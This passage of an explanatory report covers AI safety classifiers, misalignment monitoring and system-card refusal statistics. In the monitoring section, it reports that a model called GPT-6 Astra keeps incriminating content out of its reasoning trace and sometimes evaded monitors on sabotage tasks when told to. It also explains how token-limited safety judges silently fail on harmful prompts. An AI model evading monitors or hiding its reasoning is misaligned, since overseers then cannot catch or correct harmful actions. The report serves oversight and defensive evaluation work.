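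An invented example shows the savings. Suppose the quick screen costs 1 unit per message, the reasoning check costs 100, and the screen passes on 3% of messages:

average cost = 1 + 0.03 × 100 = 4 units

That is a twenty-fifth of the computation needed to run the safety reasoner on every message. But the reasoner never checks messages that the screen lets through. If the screen catches 95% of dangerous messages and the reasoner catches 98% of those, the whole system catches 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%. Giving the reasoner more tokens can't raise that above 95%.

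The screen should therefore err on the side of sending messages to the reasoner. OpenAI uses more than one screening classifier and sends a message to the reasoner if any of them flags it. If two classifiers each missed 5% of dangerous messages independently, together they would miss 0.25%. Real classifiers tend to miss some of the same messages, so the actual gain is probably smaller.

Some of these screens are activation classifiers, which are similar to the probes that researchers use. They read the internal state that the model has already computed while writing, so they need little extra computation. In higher-risk uses, the system also stops sending words to the user if the internal state suggests that harmful text is coming. It then runs a separate check and either resumes or blocks the response. This partly deals with the problem of answers that begin before the reasoning has finished.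 Since internal states differ between models, OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one.

The combined system can err by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on a set of biology requests. The system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and 4.7% of the harmless ones, a gap of 78 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 66.2% and 1%, a gap of 65 points. Astra separated the two groups better but refused more harmless requests. The test counted vague answers as refusals, and it can't separate the model's contribution to the change from that of the classifiers.

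OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the user did not ask for or authorise. Another model reads Astra's reasoning trace, actions and conversation whenever Astra uses software tools, except in one older interface. The company says this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no percentage. The agent doesn't wait for the monitor, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor stops it.

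More computation for the monitor helps only if the trace contains evidence of misbehavior. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its trace and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. In OpenAI's other tests, where testers did not tell it to evade monitors, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

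Anthropic charges users for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, including requests about biology and distillation. According to its help page, the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, since an attacker who tries thousands of wordings has to pay for the failed attempts. Legitimate researchers also pay when the classifier blocks them by mistake, though Anthropic charges only in the categories where it found false alarms to be rarest.

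### When a reasoning judge runs out of tokens

A reasoning model can serve as a safety check only if it has enough tokens to reach a verdict. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three reasoning models to rate how unsafe each of 100 prompts was, from 0 to 1. Half were harmless, and half were harmful requests with added text designed to fool a classifier. Leong ran each model with a limit of 16 tokens, then 500. These limits covered both the hidden reasoning and the visible score.

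| Judge | Valid scores, 16-token limit | Valid scores, 500-token limit | AUROC, 500-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.000 |
| o4-mini | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 1.000 |

With the smaller token limit, the judge models used every token on reasoning and returned an empty reply. With the larger limit, they ranked every harmful prompt they scored above every harmless one, so the earlier failure was due to the limit rather than a lack of ability.

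The effect of an empty reply depends on how the surrounding software treats it. Leong's program counted it as the highest level of danger, so harmless prompts looked unsafe. A program that counted it as safe would let every harmful request through, with no error message to warn the operator. Leong has no evidence that any company does this, and recommends treating an empty reply as a failed check.

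A less extreme limit could be harder to notice. For o3 at low effort, Leong fitted this curve to the share of prompts that received a valid score:

share with a valid score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (T − T₅₀)))

Here T is the token limit, T₅₀ is the limit at which half the prompts get a score, and k sets how steeply the share of scored prompts rises. For harmless prompts, T₅₀ was 46 tokens and k was 0.173. For harmful ones, T₅₀ was 117 tokens and k was 0.047. With a limit of 80 tokens, the curve predicts valid scores for more than 99% of harmless prompts, but o3 produced them for only about 13% of harmful ones. An operator who tested this limit on ordinary traffic would see almost no failures, even though the check would fail on most harmful requests.

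These results don't show that o3 thinks longer because a request is harmful, since the harmful prompts were also longer and contained strange added text, and Leong did not separate their effects. The 500-token limit may not suit other judges. In a smaller test with limits of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini returned no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may need a different limit.

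Lowering a token limit to save money can weaken safety, as can running fewer loops in a recurrent-depth model. An operator can guard against this by measuring valid scores separately on harmful prompts whenever the limit, effort setting or judge changes.

### What system cards report about thinking

Companies can run the same model with thinking on and off, or at several effort levels, so the system cards they publish with new models could provide some of the best evidence on whether thinking makes a widely used model safer. Recent cards include less of this evidence than they could.

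Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, combines the results with thinking on and off into one figure for each Sonnet and Opus model. For the Mythos and Fable models, which always think, it reports only results with thinking on. The tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Each cell in this table gives the result for the model alone, then the result for the model with the instructions it receives in Anthropic's chat app.

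| Model | Thinking | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | On and off combined | 96.65% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | On and off combined | 97.71% → 98.29% | 0.40% → 0.99% |
| Opus 4.8 | On and off combined | 97.46% → 98.79% | 0.35% → 0.55% |
| Fable 5 | Always on | 96.94% → 98.51% | 0.01% → 0.49% |

The combined figure for Sonnet 5, 96.65%, doesn't show whether thinking affects the model's safety. If the two conditions count equally, the model could have scored 96.65% both with and without thinking. It could also have scored 99.65% with thinking and 93.65% without, in which case turning thinking off would make harmful responses about 18 times as common. The reverse is possible too, since several open models were safer without thinking. A developer who wants to turn thinking off to save money can't tell from the card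 which of these is true, and the margin of error of 0.15 percentage points doesn't cover this uncertainty.

Combining results with and without thinking also complicates comparisons between models. Opus 4.8 refused 0.35% of harmless requests and Fable 5 only 0.01%, but thinking could explain the whole difference, rather than Fable being better at recognising such requests. Opus's combined figure would be 0.35% if it refused 0.01% with thinking and 0.69% without. Anthropic's 2025 card for Opus 4.1 did report over-refusal separately for standard and extended thinking, and showed no clear difference.

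The card has more detail on the effect of instructions. When Sonnet 5 was given the chat app's instructions, its rate of harmful responses fell from 3.35% to 0.80%, while its over-refusal rate rose from 0.59% to 1.54%. According to Anthropic, many of the harmful responses were to questions about illegal drugs, where harm-reduction advice sometimes included specific doses. A written rule corrected much of this, which is consistent with the experiments on safety reminders.

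The GPT-6 Astra card has a similar limitation, because its tables for biology refusals and fixed jailbreaks give one score per model, with no breakdown by effort level. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, and Astra resisted 97.3%. Part of that gap comes from the prompts, which OpenAI generated with systems it had instructed to break its earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes simple memorisation a less likely explanation. OpenAI credits new robustness training for the improvement, but a single score per model can't show whether Astra resists as well at low effort as at max.

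Anthropic could publish the missing comparison for Sonnet and Opus without new experiments, because it already runs these tests in both conditions. To compare effort levels, a company would have to repeat the harmful and harmless requests at each setting and report both error rates and the number of thinking tokens the model used.
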